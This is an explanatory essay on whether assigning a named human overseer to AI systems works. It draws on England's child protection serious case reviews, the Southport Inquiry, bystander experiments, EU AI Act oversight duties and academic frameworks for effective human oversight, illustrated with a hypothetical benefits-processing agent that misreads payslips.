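# What child protection serious case reviews teach about assigning a named human overseer for AI systems

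## What serious case reviews are and what they keep finding

Agencies in England held a serious case review when a child died or was seriously harmed and abuse or neglect was known or suspected. The system ran from 1988 to 2019, and a similar one has since replaced it. Reviewers often found that several agencies had each known something about the child, but nobody had put the information together or acted on it in time. Organisations that use AI systems face a similar problem, and the obvious remedy is to name one person to watch each system and step in when it goes wrong. Child protection can help show whether that remedy works, because councils have long assigned each family's case to a named worker, and reviewers have described at length what happened when this was not enough.

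### How child protection in England works

Four kinds of organisation do most child protection work. The local council runs children's social care, the department that employs social workers and has the main legal duty to protect children. The police investigate crimes against children and can take a child to safety in an emergency. Midwives, family doctors, hospital staff and health visitors (nurses who call on families with young children) see injuries, missed appointments and newborn babies. Only schools see most school-age children on most weekdays. Each organisation keeps its own records. The law makes the council, the police and the local health service body jointly responsible for the local arrangements, so even formally no single organisation is in charge.

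A referral is a message to children's social care from someone worried about a child, such as a teacher, police officer, neighbour or relative. Social care staff then decide whether to take no further action, offer the family help or look more closely. If they have reasonable cause to suspect that the child is suffering significant harm, or is likely to, the council must make a child protection enquiry. Professionals usually call this a "section 47 enquiry", after the part of the Children Act 1989 that requires it. A social worker sees the child, talks to the parents and asks the other agencies what they know. If the enquiry confirms the concern, the agencies meet and can put the child on a child protection plan. A "child in need" plan is for less serious cases and depends on the parents' consent.

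The allocated social worker is the person the council assigns to the case. She visits the family, writes the assessment, makes sure the plan is carried out and reminds other agencies to do what they promised. She also has other families to look after, and a manager supervises her. She cannot give orders to a doctor or a police officer.

Child protection enquiries have grown much faster than referrals. *Serious case reviews 1998 to 2019* (Dickens, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports that referrals rose about 14% between 2004 and 2019, from 572,700 to 650,900. Over the same years enquiries rose from 72,100 to 201,200, or from one for every eight referrals to one for every three. Both figures tend to jump after a well-publicised death, so they reflect nervousness about risk as well as risk itself. The worst outcomes are very rare. In the period of the last overview, 168,640 children went onto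 a child protection plan and 40 died or suffered serious harm while on one, or roughly one in 4,200, which means most social workers will never have such a case.

### What triggered a review, and who wrote it

The criteria changed between editions of *Working Together*, the government's guidance to the agencies, but the core stayed the same. The agencies had to hold a review if a child had died and they knew or suspected that abuse or neglect was a factor. They could hold one if a child had survived serious harm, they knew or suspected abuse or neglect, and there was cause for concern about how the agencies had worked together. From 2015 they had to review these cases of serious harm too, unless there was definitive evidence that no such concern existed.

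Both tests leave room for judgement, and local agencies used it. Dickens and colleagues point out that the number of reviews of deaths directly caused by maltreatment stayed at about 28 a year until 2017. The total varied because of the other cases, where someone had to decide whether harm was "serious" or whether neglect had contributed enough to count. Larger authorities held fewer reviews per head of population. The number of reviews is therefore a poor guide to the number of children harmed.

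In the later years of the system, the local safeguarding children board, a committee of the main agencies, commissioned each review and appointed an independent reviewer to write it. The agencies supplied their records and an account of their own part in the case. The purpose was, and still is, to learn from the case. Under the current guidance, quoted in Research in Practice's *‘Radical’ shift needed in child safeguarding reviews* (2025), reviewers should identify improvements that would keep children safer. Blame is a matter for employers, professional regulators and the courts.

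### From 1988 to the present system

Local agencies had looked into individual deaths before, but the formal system dates from July 1988, when the government published the first *Working Together* on the same day as the report of an inquiry into child abuse cases in Cleveland. Reviewers were to establish the facts, judge whether decisions had been reasonable, check whether staff had followed procedures, consider whether services had matched the need, and recommend action. The government hoped each review would take two or three weeks.

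The process later became slower. A 1999 revision narrowed the aim to lessons about how agencies work together, and called for at least as much effort on acting on the recommendations as on the review itself. Boards had to publish a summary from 1999 and, from 2010, normally the whole report without names. Ofsted, the inspectorate for schools and children's services, graded the reviews for four years. In 2007–08 it found 14 of 41 inadequate and none outstanding; by 2010–11 it found 6 of 117 inadequate and 5 outstanding. The grades had improved, but local professionals complained that Ofsted was grading the written report rather than what people had learned from it.

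In 2016 the government-commissioned Wood review called the serious case review a "discredited model". Critics said reviewers took too long, described what had happened without asking why, and made more recommendations than anyone could carry out. The government phased in a replacement during 2018 and 2019, and no agency could start a serious case review after September 2019.

Under the new arrangements, a council that knows or suspects that abuse or neglect was behind a child's death or serious harm must notify the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, an independent national body with members from social care, policing, health, education and charities. It should do so within five working days. The local agencies then carry out a rapid review, a short first examination of the case. If they think there is more to learn, they commission a local child safeguarding practice review, the closest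 equivalent to the old serious case review. The Panel can commission a national review of cases that are complex or of national importance. The older name is still convenient for both local and national reviews.

### What the overviews of 1998 to 2019 found

Each review covers one child, so the government paid researchers to read the reviews in bulk and produce overviews, of which there are nine. The first two covered samples of 40 cases each, partly because nobody had kept proper central records. For the last seven, teams based at the University of East Anglia gathered data on more than 1,700 cases.

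The final overview, *Learning for the future* (Dickens, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), covers 235 cases from April 2017 to September 2019. In 131 of them the child died. More than a third of the children were under one year old, and neglect featured in three-quarters of the reports that the researchers could obtain. Children's social care had an open case on 57% of the children at the time of the incident, had closed its case on another 19%, and had never known 23%. An open case would normally have an allocated social worker, so more than half of the children probably already had a named person responsible for their case, which suggests that naming someone is not enough.

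The most familiar failing is poor information-sharing. Staff in one agency knew something relevant and did not pass it on, or passed it on in a form that meant little to the people who received it. Fear of breaking data protection law came up in the first overview, and the overview of 2011–14 still discussed it in depth. Databases helped less than people had hoped. Dickens and colleagues warn that an electronic system can give false reassurance that someone has received and understood a piece of information. In their study of the last 235 cases, they add that exchanging information is necessary but not sufficient, because professionals also have to "translate" what they know for colleagues in other disciplines.

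Staff also lost sight of the children themselves. They hardly spoke to some, and others were out when the visitor came, away from school, missing, or too frightened to say anything. Listening includes watching how a child behaves, and the last overview strongly criticised professionals for often being reluctant to protect a child who had not clearly told them about sexual abuse. When children did tell, poor investigations sometimes left them where they were.

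A third finding is that staff took parents' accounts at face value. Reviewers say they lacked professional curiosity, the habit of testing what one is told. One obstacle to it is what reviewers call disguised compliance, in which a parent only appears to cooperate, for example by repeatedly making appointments and missing them. All but one of the overviews mention it. These mistakes are easier to see in hindsight. Social workers need parents' trust to be let into the home, and reviewers have criticised staff for showing too little trust as well as too much.

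The fourth concerns unresolved disagreements between professionals. In the overview of 2003–05, researchers found that staff hesitated to challenge colleagues in other agencies because they lacked confidence, knowledge, experience or status. Those who did challenge rarely pursued the matter to a conclusion. Fifteen years later the pattern was much the same. Often one agency had information that pointed to danger, but the others did not accept or understand it. Of everything on the list, this comes closest to the complaint that no one owned the risk, because someone had seen the risk but could not make anyone else act.

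Reviewers also regularly complained that staff never revised their first assessments when new facts arrived, and that nobody had asked about fathers and boyfriends. Dickens and colleagues think the same mistakes recur because the work is ambiguous and hard and keeps presenting the same dilemmas. They do not think the repetition proves that professionals refuse to learn. They also caution that these cases are unusual and that reviewers read them with hindsight, though inspections and other research have found similar problems.

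### What recurs now

Reviews under the new system keep finding the same problems. *Annual review of LCSPRs and rapid reviews*, an early study of these reviews, found well-known themes again, including communication between agencies and opportunities to be curious. It also found that reviewers rarely explained why practitioners had decided as they did, and it called "lack of professional curiosity" a cliché. *Multi-agency working and information sharing*, a briefing by the children's charity NSPCC on reviews published between 2017 and 2023, calls the problems in both areas perennial.

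Donna Ohdedar, who works on such reviews, discusses the Panel's latest annual report, for 2024–25, in The Safeguarding and Domestic Abuse Sector Podcast's *The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel Annual Report 2024–25* (2026). She highlights the vulnerability of babies and the danger to children when neglect, domestic abuse, parents' mental illness, drug or alcohol misuse and poverty combine. Mental health and online harms play a growing part. According to EdCentral's *Babies account for most serious safeguarding incidents in England*, babies under one accounted for a third of serious incidents, and notifications fell by 21%.

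That fall is weak evidence that fewer children came to harm. The Department for Education's *Serious incident notifications* (2025) shows a 17% drop in notifications in the same year, from 405 to 338. The two counts differ because the department includes every death of a child in council care, whatever the cause, and goes by the date of notification. But the department knows that councils fail to report some incidents, and it cannot tell whether fewer children came to harm or fewer councils reported it. In the following year, to March 2026, *Serious incident notifications* shows a rise to 357, of which 160 concerned deaths and 188 serious harm. The department now considers the series too unreliable to support decisions and proposes to stop publishing it.

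Subject to that warning, some agency knew the child, or had known the child in the past, in 86% of notifications in the year to March 2025. Only 11% concerned a child on a child protection plan, and another 10% a child on a child in need plan. Councils interpret "known" differently, so the 86% figure is uncertain. Still, the typical child in these statistics had come to some agency's attention but was on neither kind of plan.

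The newest numbers come from the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Q4 rapid review analysis*, published in September 2026, on incidents between January and March of that year. Agencies submitted 60 rapid reviews. Half concerned a death, and 48% concerned a child under one. "Hidden males", meaning men in a child's life whom the agencies had overlooked or never assessed, were a theme in 30%. The first overview, on cases from 1998 to 2001, had already reported that files contained too little about fathers, step-parents and partners.

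### Overload and "alert fatigue"

The overviews of serious case reviews mostly describe two problems similar to alert fatigue, though they use other terms. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings after many have proved false or unimportant, and readers who know hospitals or control rooms may want to apply the term to some of these findings. It comes from medicine and engineering, where the warnings are typically alarms from a monitor or messages on a screen.

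Researchers describe "overwhelmed practitioners" with too many cases and too little time to think about any of them. Another problem is what Dickens and colleagues call the normalisation of neglect. They studied 12 reports closely and found that where neglect is common, it becomes an unremarkable part of children's lives, which professionals often fail to notice. Poverty makes this worse because staff struggle to tell a poor home from a neglectful one, and some become used to both.

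Overload and growing used to neglect both differ somewhat from alert fatigue, which strictly requires a history of warnings that came to nothing. An overloaded social worker may believe every warning but lack the time to follow it up. One who has grown used to neglect has seen real signs of harm, not false alarms, but no longer treats them as signs. English social workers may well have had many warnings come to nothing. Councils made 201,200 child protection enquiries in the year to March 2019, and 52,300 children were on a child protection plan at the end of it. But the first figure counts enquiries over a year and the second counts children on a single date, and neither measures social workers' attention.

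## The named overseer: definition, legal duties and the argument for having one

A named overseer is one person whom an organisation assigns to watch a particular AI system in use and to intervene when it goes wrong. The closest equivalent in child protection is the allocated social worker. The idea appeals because colleagues know whom to tell when something looks odd, and because the overseer learns how the system normally behaves and cannot assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

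Suppose a council uses an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, to handle housing benefit claims. The agent checks each application against payslips and tenancy records, writes to claimants when a document is missing, and approves or refuses the claim. The software company that built the agent is the provider, and the council, as the organisation using it, is the deployer. After the provider updates the software, the agent starts reading monthly payslips as weekly ones. It calculates many claimants' incomes at more than four times the true amount and refuses people who are entitled to help.

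### The overseer and four similar roles

The council's named overseer is a senior benefits officer who watches the agent's decisions as it makes them. She should notice that refusals have jumped, find out why, and stop the agent until the provider has fixed it.

The system's owner is the manager who bought the agent, pays for it out of his budget and decides what it may do. He might look at its results once a quarter. The everyday users are the benefits officers who rely on its decisions, for example when a claimant rings to ask about a refusal. Each of them sees only a few refusals, any one of which could be correct. The executive who answers for the agent is the council's finance director, who has to explain it to councillors and the press but may not know how to switch it off. Legal liability usually falls on an organisation. A refused claimant would appeal against the council's decision,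 and the council might then try to recover its losses from the provider.

All four could do their jobs properly while the agent kept refusing valid claims for weeks, because only the overseer is responsible for catching the error while it is happening.

Small organisations will often give one person two of these roles, and the duties can conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a manager who uses an AI hiring tool to pick the best candidates and also has to check the tool for unfairness. Her duties conflict if she can only correct the unfairness by interviewing people who look weaker on paper. A benefits officer with a target for clearing claims would have a similar reason to leave the agent running.

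### What EU law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act sets out the most detailed legal duties. It came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, the last main one in August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The Act does not apply to English councils, but a council in an EU country that used the benefits agent would normally have to follow these rules.

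Article 14 is mainly about the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the provider must enable overseers to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
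- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Sterz and colleagues call this a loose collection of items. They note that it singles out automation bias but omits tiredness, motivation and other biases that also affect overseers. It also covers the system's output but does not mention its input. That gap would matter to the council, because the agent's refusal letters might look reasonable to anyone who did not know how it had read the payslips.

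Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Naming someone is therefore not enough if that person is a trainee, or needs three signatures to pause the agent. But "natural persons" is plural, and the sentence does not require a council to appoint a single overseer or to tell anyone who the overseer is.

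Some organisations seem to have done no more than name an overseer. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that teams often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. A chart can show who has the job, but it is poor evidence of training and no evidence that anyone is monitoring the system.

The Act's oversight rules set a minimum number of people for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a camera against a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it. Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* lists this duty under Article 14. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

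None of these duties binds anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the national authorities. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. A council that started using the benefits agent today and never significantly changed its design could wait more than three and a half years before the law required it to assign an overseer.

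The amending law did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it softened a separate duty to train staff in general. Providers and deployers must now "support the development" of their staff's understanding of AI, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26, however, still requires the overseer to be competent. The European Commission must now also issue guidelines on Article 26, which may settle how much competence and support is enough.

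### Schemes that name a person for each agent

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends that organisations divide responsibility for their agents clearly among decision-makers, technical teams and users, and set checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's next action.

Microsoft has built a similar idea into Entra, the software many companies use to control who can log in to what. Entra can give an AI agent its own identity, much like an employee's account. The agent then has an owner, who looks after the technical settings, and a sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose and decides whether it keeps its access.

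These schemes stop organisations losing track of which agents they are running and who set them up. But Microsoft's sponsor is more like the manager who bought the benefits agent than the officer who watches it. A sponsor could confirm every few months that the council still needed the agent, and meet all the scheme's requirements, without learning that the agent had misread any payslips.

### What makes an overseer effective

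Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, define effective oversight by its purpose, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

The first is causal power. She must be able to change what the system does, or at least its effects. A broken stop button gives her none, and neither does a problem report form that nobody reads. The paper calls these "pseudo-options". The benefits officer has causal power if she can pause the agent or reverse its refusals before claimants fall behind with their rent.

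The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect. The benefits officer could stop the agent without understanding the software update, provided she could see that refusals had doubled since Monday and knew that this was unusual.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Drunk or exhausted people lack it, and so do people whose work is so dull that a normal person could not keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone whose job is to watch over a fleet of self-driving vehicles when almost nothing ever happens.

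Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, meaning that she must want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversaw a university admissions system could have all the power and knowledge he needed and use them to mark down applicants he disliked.

The first three conditions are also roughly what philosophers require before they hold someone morally responsible for an outcome. The paper therefore defines effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the benefits officer cannot see the refusals or cannot stop the agent, then on this account she is not morally responsible for the harm, even if she is the appointed overseer. She may still get the blame, a position that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

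*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that people in the overseer's position see it in much the same way. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice about what to do felt that they had known less, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash, than those who did. Feelings about an imaginary accident are modest evidence about real workplaces, but they suggest that giving someone the title without any real options may not produce the sense of ownership that was the reason for naming her.

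Sterz and colleagues also point out that holding an overseer to account can backfire. Expecting to have to explain herself may make her more attentive. But if she has to file a report every time she overrules the system, she may let a doubtful decision stand when she is unsure she could justify overruling it.

The four conditions are a definition, and the paper does not test them on anyone. A person who can see a risk, can stop it, is fit to act and wants to act will usually reduce it, but how often real overseers meet all four conditions depends on the system, the workload and the employer. The paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and sets no threshold for how much is enough. The definition is most useful as a checklist of what else has to go right after an organisation names an overseer.

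### One overseer or several

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on these conditions but put less weight on the individual. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several disciplines. They agree that organisations must explicitly assign people to oversight and train them, but they say the work may have to be spread over several people, and they argue for at least three layers of oversight.

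In the real-time layer, someone watches individual outputs and can correct them before they do harm. In the systemic layer, someone looks at results over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned or retrained. In the compliance layer, someone checks that the organisation follows the law and its contracts. One person may fill more than one of these roles.

The payslip error shows why the layers matter. An officer who reads claims one at a time sees a series of refusals, each with a plausible reason. An analyst who compares weekly totals sees the jump in refusals but may not have the authority to stop the agent. A council with a single overseer would have to give her both views and enough time to examine them.

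Air traffic control is one of the framework's worked examples. Controllers use AI tools that predict where aircraft will go, warn of possible collisions and suggest new routes. Each controller oversees the tools for one sector of airspace, and can accept, change or ignore a suggestion. A supervisor watches several sectors, tracks how well the tools are performing and how busy the controllers are, and can merge or split sectors to even out the work. Both can overrule the tools or switch off one that is malfunctioning.

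This is a good argument against insisting on exactly one overseer. The controller knows her own sector in detail but cannot see that colleagues elsewhere are getting the same false warnings. The supervisor can see that pattern but could not direct every aircraft herself. Still, Gaube and colleagues list the controllers' heavy workload and unclear responsibilities between the controller and her supervisor among the reasons this arrangement could fail. They found a similar danger when they applied the framework to an AI system that scores job interviews, where each of two formally designated overseers might leave a problem to the other.

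These examples are theoretical, so they show where an arrangement could go wrong but not how often it does. Air traffic control is also an unusually favourable case, with highly trained staff, strict regulation and records of every action a controller takes, and few councils oversee their software under such conditions.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study of what overseers want. In four workshops, people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exam exercises, with 41 answers to each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, participants asked for a clear account of their role, responsibilities and tasks, which supports assigning the job explicitly. They also wanted to discuss the work with other overseers,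 which a sole overseer cannot do.

The definition of a named overseer allows an organisation to name one person for each layer and say which of them decides when they disagree. But if it names only one person and she can see only one layer, it cannot expect her to catch everything.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for some form of it. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. They follow bad advice from algorithms and overrule good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably fix this. He also argues that the policies give governments a reason to use flawed systems they might otherwise have had to reject.

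Suppose the councillors learn before buying the agent that it wrongly refuses one valid claim in twenty. They might well vote against it. But they may vote for it if the finance director tells them that an experienced officer will oversee every decision, even though nobody has checked whether she can spot the wrong refusals. Naming her would then have led to more wrong refusals than having no overseer, because the council would not have bought the agent without her.

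Green proposes "institutional oversight". An agency that wants to use an algorithm in a decision would first have to justify using one at all, and produce evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The burden of proof would move from the officer overseeing the algorithm to the agency that wants to use it.

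Sterz and colleagues reply that it is too early to dismiss human oversight, since few people have said precisely what would make it effective. They read the evidence as mixed. One of the more encouraging studies they cite is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff at an American child abuse hotline who used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. The staff were experienced and had other information about the family, which may be why they did better than Green would expect.

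A further, practical reply is that institutional oversight mostly happens before a system goes into use. A council could have passed Green's review in January and still need someone to notice when an update in June broke the agent. A careful council would want both institutional oversight and a person watching the system in use.

Even so, Green seems right that whoever relies on human oversight should have to show that it works. The hotline study shows only that some people can catch some errors under good conditions, so a council that relies on the benefits officer to catch this one ought to have evidence that she can.

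### The argument in seven premises

The case for a named overseer usually goes no further than the observation that nobody was in charge. Spelled out in full, it needs seven premises:

1. Harm went unprevented because no one owned the risk.
2. Naming one person makes that person own it.
3. The information reaches that person.
4. She notices what matters in it.
5. She judges it soundly.
6. She can act on her judgement.
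7. Oversight of AI is enough like child protection for the lesson to carry over.

To own a risk is to accept the duty to assess it and to see that someone deals with it. The first premise of the argument for a named overseer is that the children in serious case reviews came to harm mainly because nobody owned the risk. If the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of staff, giving the risk an owner would not have saved them. The second premise is that naming someone makes that person own the risk. This is less obvious than it sounds, since a person can hold a title for years without accepting the duty that goes with it.

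Premises 3 to 6 cover the stages of the overseer's work and correspond closely to the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for monitoring and intervention. For the benefits officer, they mean that she receives the refusal figures, notices the jump, attributes it to a fault instead of a run of weak claims, and can stop the agent on a Friday afternoon when the manager who owns it is away. The last premise is there because much of the evidence on naming one person comes from work with families, and software differs from a family in many ways.

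The argument needs all of these premises, so moderate confidence in each gives little confidence in the conclusion. Suppose that naming someone gives the risk a real owner 90% of the time, and that each of the next four steps also succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The overseer would then prevent the harm in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). At 80% per step, the figure falls to about 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the steps are not really independent. An overworked officer is likely to both miss and misjudge things, while a well-supported one may do everything right. If successes go together like this, the overseer will prevent the harm more often than the result of multiplying the probabilities.

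Preventing a third of the harm would still be worth a lot, as long as the council did not relax its other precautions because it had an overseer. The next seven sections each test one premise, in the order listed.

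## Diffused responsibility: when several agencies are involved and none acts

The argument's first premise is that no one prevented the harm because no one owned the risk. That can happen in at least three ways. Suppose the smoke alarm in a shared house has a flat battery. The risk is unassigned if the tenants never gave anyone the job of testing the alarm. There is mutual reliance if all four tenants agreed to keep an eye on it and each assumes that another has done so. There is a hand-off if one tenant took the job, emailed the landlord about the battery and thought no more about it, even though the alarm still doesn't work.

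Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act, so strictly the term covers only mutual reliance. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Giving one named tenant the job solves the problem if nobody had it, and may end mutual reliance if the others know she has it. It does little about a hand-off, because the tenant who emailed the landlord already had the job.

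### The Southport attack

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport, England. He murdered three girls and injured eight other children and two adults. The government set up a public inquiry under Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, which published its first-phase report in April 2026 (Southport Inquiry, 2026). This was not a serious case review, and it concerned a danger that a child posed to others, whereas the reviews mostly concern harm to the child. But it involved many of the same kinds of agencies and made a similar complaint. Fulford's "single most important conclusion" is that agencies kept passing the risk to one another and nobody accepted responsibility for it. He refers to the attacker only as AR.

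In October 2019, when AR was 13, he told the helpline Childline that he wanted to kill another pupil. Police visited him at home, where he admitted carrying a knife to school about ten times. His school expelled him. Staff at his next school, The Acorns, became alarmed by his interest in school shootings and looked for help, but the child mental health service in Lancashire, where he lived, declined the referral because his family doctor was in neighbouring Sefton. On 4 December the school warned a police officer by email that AR could "fall through the cracks". A week later he returned to his old school with a hockey stick and a kitchen knife, looking for a boy he believed had bullied him. When staff chased him, he attacked another pupil at random with the stick.

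Fulford thinks that from that day every agency involved should have concluded that AR posed a high risk to others. On 17 December children's social care held a meeting with two police forces, two health services, both schools and Prevent, the government programme that aims to stop people becoming terrorists. They agreed that the family needed support, but found no evidence that AR or his brother was at risk of significant harm. Whether a child is at risk of such harm is the usual question in child protection, but it was the wrong one in this case. At another meeting in January, someone suggested that The Acorns had been left "holding the baby". They discussed who should assess the risk but did not settle on a lead agency.

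### The hand-offs

The Southport Inquiry lists seven examples of the failure to take ownership. Two concern Lancashire's police. In December 2019 their community safety team thought that Prevent became the lead agency as soon as it received a referral. Police officers also repeatedly treated their role as complete once they had made a referral to the council's multi-agency safeguarding hub, which receives and sorts concerns about children. They did so even when they kept returning to the same address. The hub did not routinely tell them what anyone had done about a referral, so they could easily believe someone was dealing with it.

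The third example is Prevent. The Acorns referred AR to it once in 2019 and twice in 2021. Each time, counter-terrorism police closed the case without sending it to a Channel panel, the local multi-agency group that arranges support for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. The second referral concerned social media posts praising Colonel Gaddafi's regime in Libya, and the third concerned material about a terrorist attack at London Bridge. Each referral looked fairly weak on its own, but Fulford found that police should have sent the case to a panel all three times, given what they ought to have known.

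A specialist mental health service for young people who may be dangerous closed AR's case in March 2020 without a structured assessment of the risk he posed to others. It said it could add little until other clinicians had finished assessing him for autism, which took until the end of the year. Children's social care repeatedly moved the case down to the council's early help service, which works with families by consent. Early help repeatedly closed it, although its work had made little or no difference. In the last example, nobody responded when The Acorns asked for a multi-agency assessment of AR's risk after the hockey stick attack.

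Most of these are hand-offs, but the agencies also relied on each other. In December 2019 the community safety team was relying on Prevent, and by the end of January Prevent was relying on the other agencies. When the Prevent officer closed the first referral, she recorded that AR was extremely vulnerable and needed support from other agencies, which she believed were already providing it. When she closed the third, she noted that he was waiting for a specialist school place that would help him.

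### A warning with no "destination"

Both patterns had the same cause. Fulford writes that concerns about harm to others lacked a "destination" because no person or agency had clear responsibility for assessing the danger quickly and dealing with it. England has arrangements for managing dangerous offenders, but a child with AR's convictions was unlikely to enter them. Prevent deals with terrorism, and AR had no obvious ideology. Child protection and early help mainly address harm to the child. Each service could therefore say, fairly truthfully, that the case belonged elsewhere.

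After the attack, senior witnesses still gave no consistent answer when the Southport Inquiry asked them who had been responsible for AR's risk. Only the council's youth justice service accepted any responsibility, and only for assessing the risk while AR was under a court order, from February 2020 to January 2021.

Fulford recommends that the inquiry's second phase consider which single agency or structure should record, monitor and coordinate the response to children who present a high risk of serious harm. It could be an existing agency, a larger multi-agency body or a new organisation. He thinks it would most likely need an identified individual within it, which is close to having a named overseer. But he says agencies must also become willing to take responsibility for a risk instead of referring it on.

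The government agrees with all 67 of the inquiry's first-phase recommendations in the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026). A new taskforce will examine how agencies decide who owns a risk, particularly when a case moves between them. Counter-terrorism police can no longer close a repeat Prevent referral without a senior officer's approval. Barlow (2026) reports in *Families hope second phase of Southport inquiry will bring change* that the second phase opened in September with two weeks of seminar-style hearings on people fixated on violence. Merrick (2026) reports in *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance* that in October an adviser to the Local Government Association asked the inquiry for clearer guidance, so that councils need not decide whether a violent person is a potential terrorist. The adviser was in effect asking where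 councils should refer such people. The second report is due in spring 2027.

The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Southport Inquiry (Vol 1)* (2026), which advises people who work with young offenders, recommends recording the responsible lead professional at the start of a court order, along with how that person will get feedback after making a referral. The feedback may well matter as much as the name. A police officer who isn't told that the hub has closed a case will probably assume the case is being dealt with and miss the chance to object.

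### Would an owner have prevented the attack?

Fulford considers it highly likely that the attack would not have happened if appropriate arrangements and reasonable resources had been in place from December 2019. His view strongly supports the first premise, and he heard far more of the evidence than any outside reader. But his findings also suggest that ownership was only part of the problem.

The youth justice service does not fit the pattern of diffused responsibility neatly, because it accepted that it was responsible for assessing AR's risk and still got the assessment wrong for most of a year. It lowered its rating from medium in March 2020 to low that December. The first assessor does not appear to have known that AR had said he intended to use the knives he carried. AR refused many of his sessions, and the service responded by seeing him less often.

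Lack of ownership is also only one of five "fundamental problems" in the Southport Inquiry's report. The others are poor information-sharing, a habit of excusing AR's behaviour because of his autism, a failure to look into what he did online, and parents who obstructed the agencies. These problems are hard to separate. In March 2022, three days after early help had closed his case again, police found AR on a bus with a knife. He told them that he had wanted to stab someone and mentioned making poison, and they took him home. Fulford believes that officers who knew his history would have arrested him and in all probability searched the house, where he had seeds for making ricin. But the two constables were still on probation and knew very little about him. A named owner would have helped that day only if she had known his history and the officers could have reached her.

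Fulford separately concludes that the attack would not have happened if AR's parents had reported what they knew in the week before it. This is also a single case, which people are studying because it ended so badly. Other boys have no doubt worried several agencies, had no one in overall charge, and hurt nobody, but we cannot learn how many from an inquiry into one attack.

The serious case reviews also count against the strong form of the premise, since more than half of the children in the last overview probably had an allocated social worker. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that lack of ownership is often one cause among several and makes the others harder to fix. A named overseer who fixes only that cause will prevent less harm than the argument implies.

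### Experiments on bystanders

Psychologists can test on a small scale how the number of witnesses affects whether anyone acts, whereas an inquiry cannot rerun events with a different number of agencies. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by John Darley and Bibb Latané. They put students at New York University in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and then seemed to have one. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four more people were listening.

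Of the students who thought they were alone with him, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person could hear and 31% of those who believed four others could. The students could not see or hear how anyone else reacted, so they were not copying other people's calm. Many of those who did nothing were visibly upset. They seem to have been torn about what to do, and the thought that somebody else might be getting help made it easier to do nothing.

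When each person is less likely to help, the chance that someone helps does not necessarily fall. If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of helping, independently of one another, the chance that at least one helps is 84% (1 − 0.69⁵). A single bystander helped 85% of the time, so on this estimate the four extra people made almost no difference to the victim's chance of getting help. The percentages are rough, because only 13 students were tested at each of the smallest and largest group sizes.

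Later research confirmed the effect but found limits to it. *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), by Peter Fischer and colleagues, combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that people were on average less likely to help when others were present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because they are easier to recognise. *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), by Richard Philpot and colleagues, examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and the victim was more likely to get help when more people were there.

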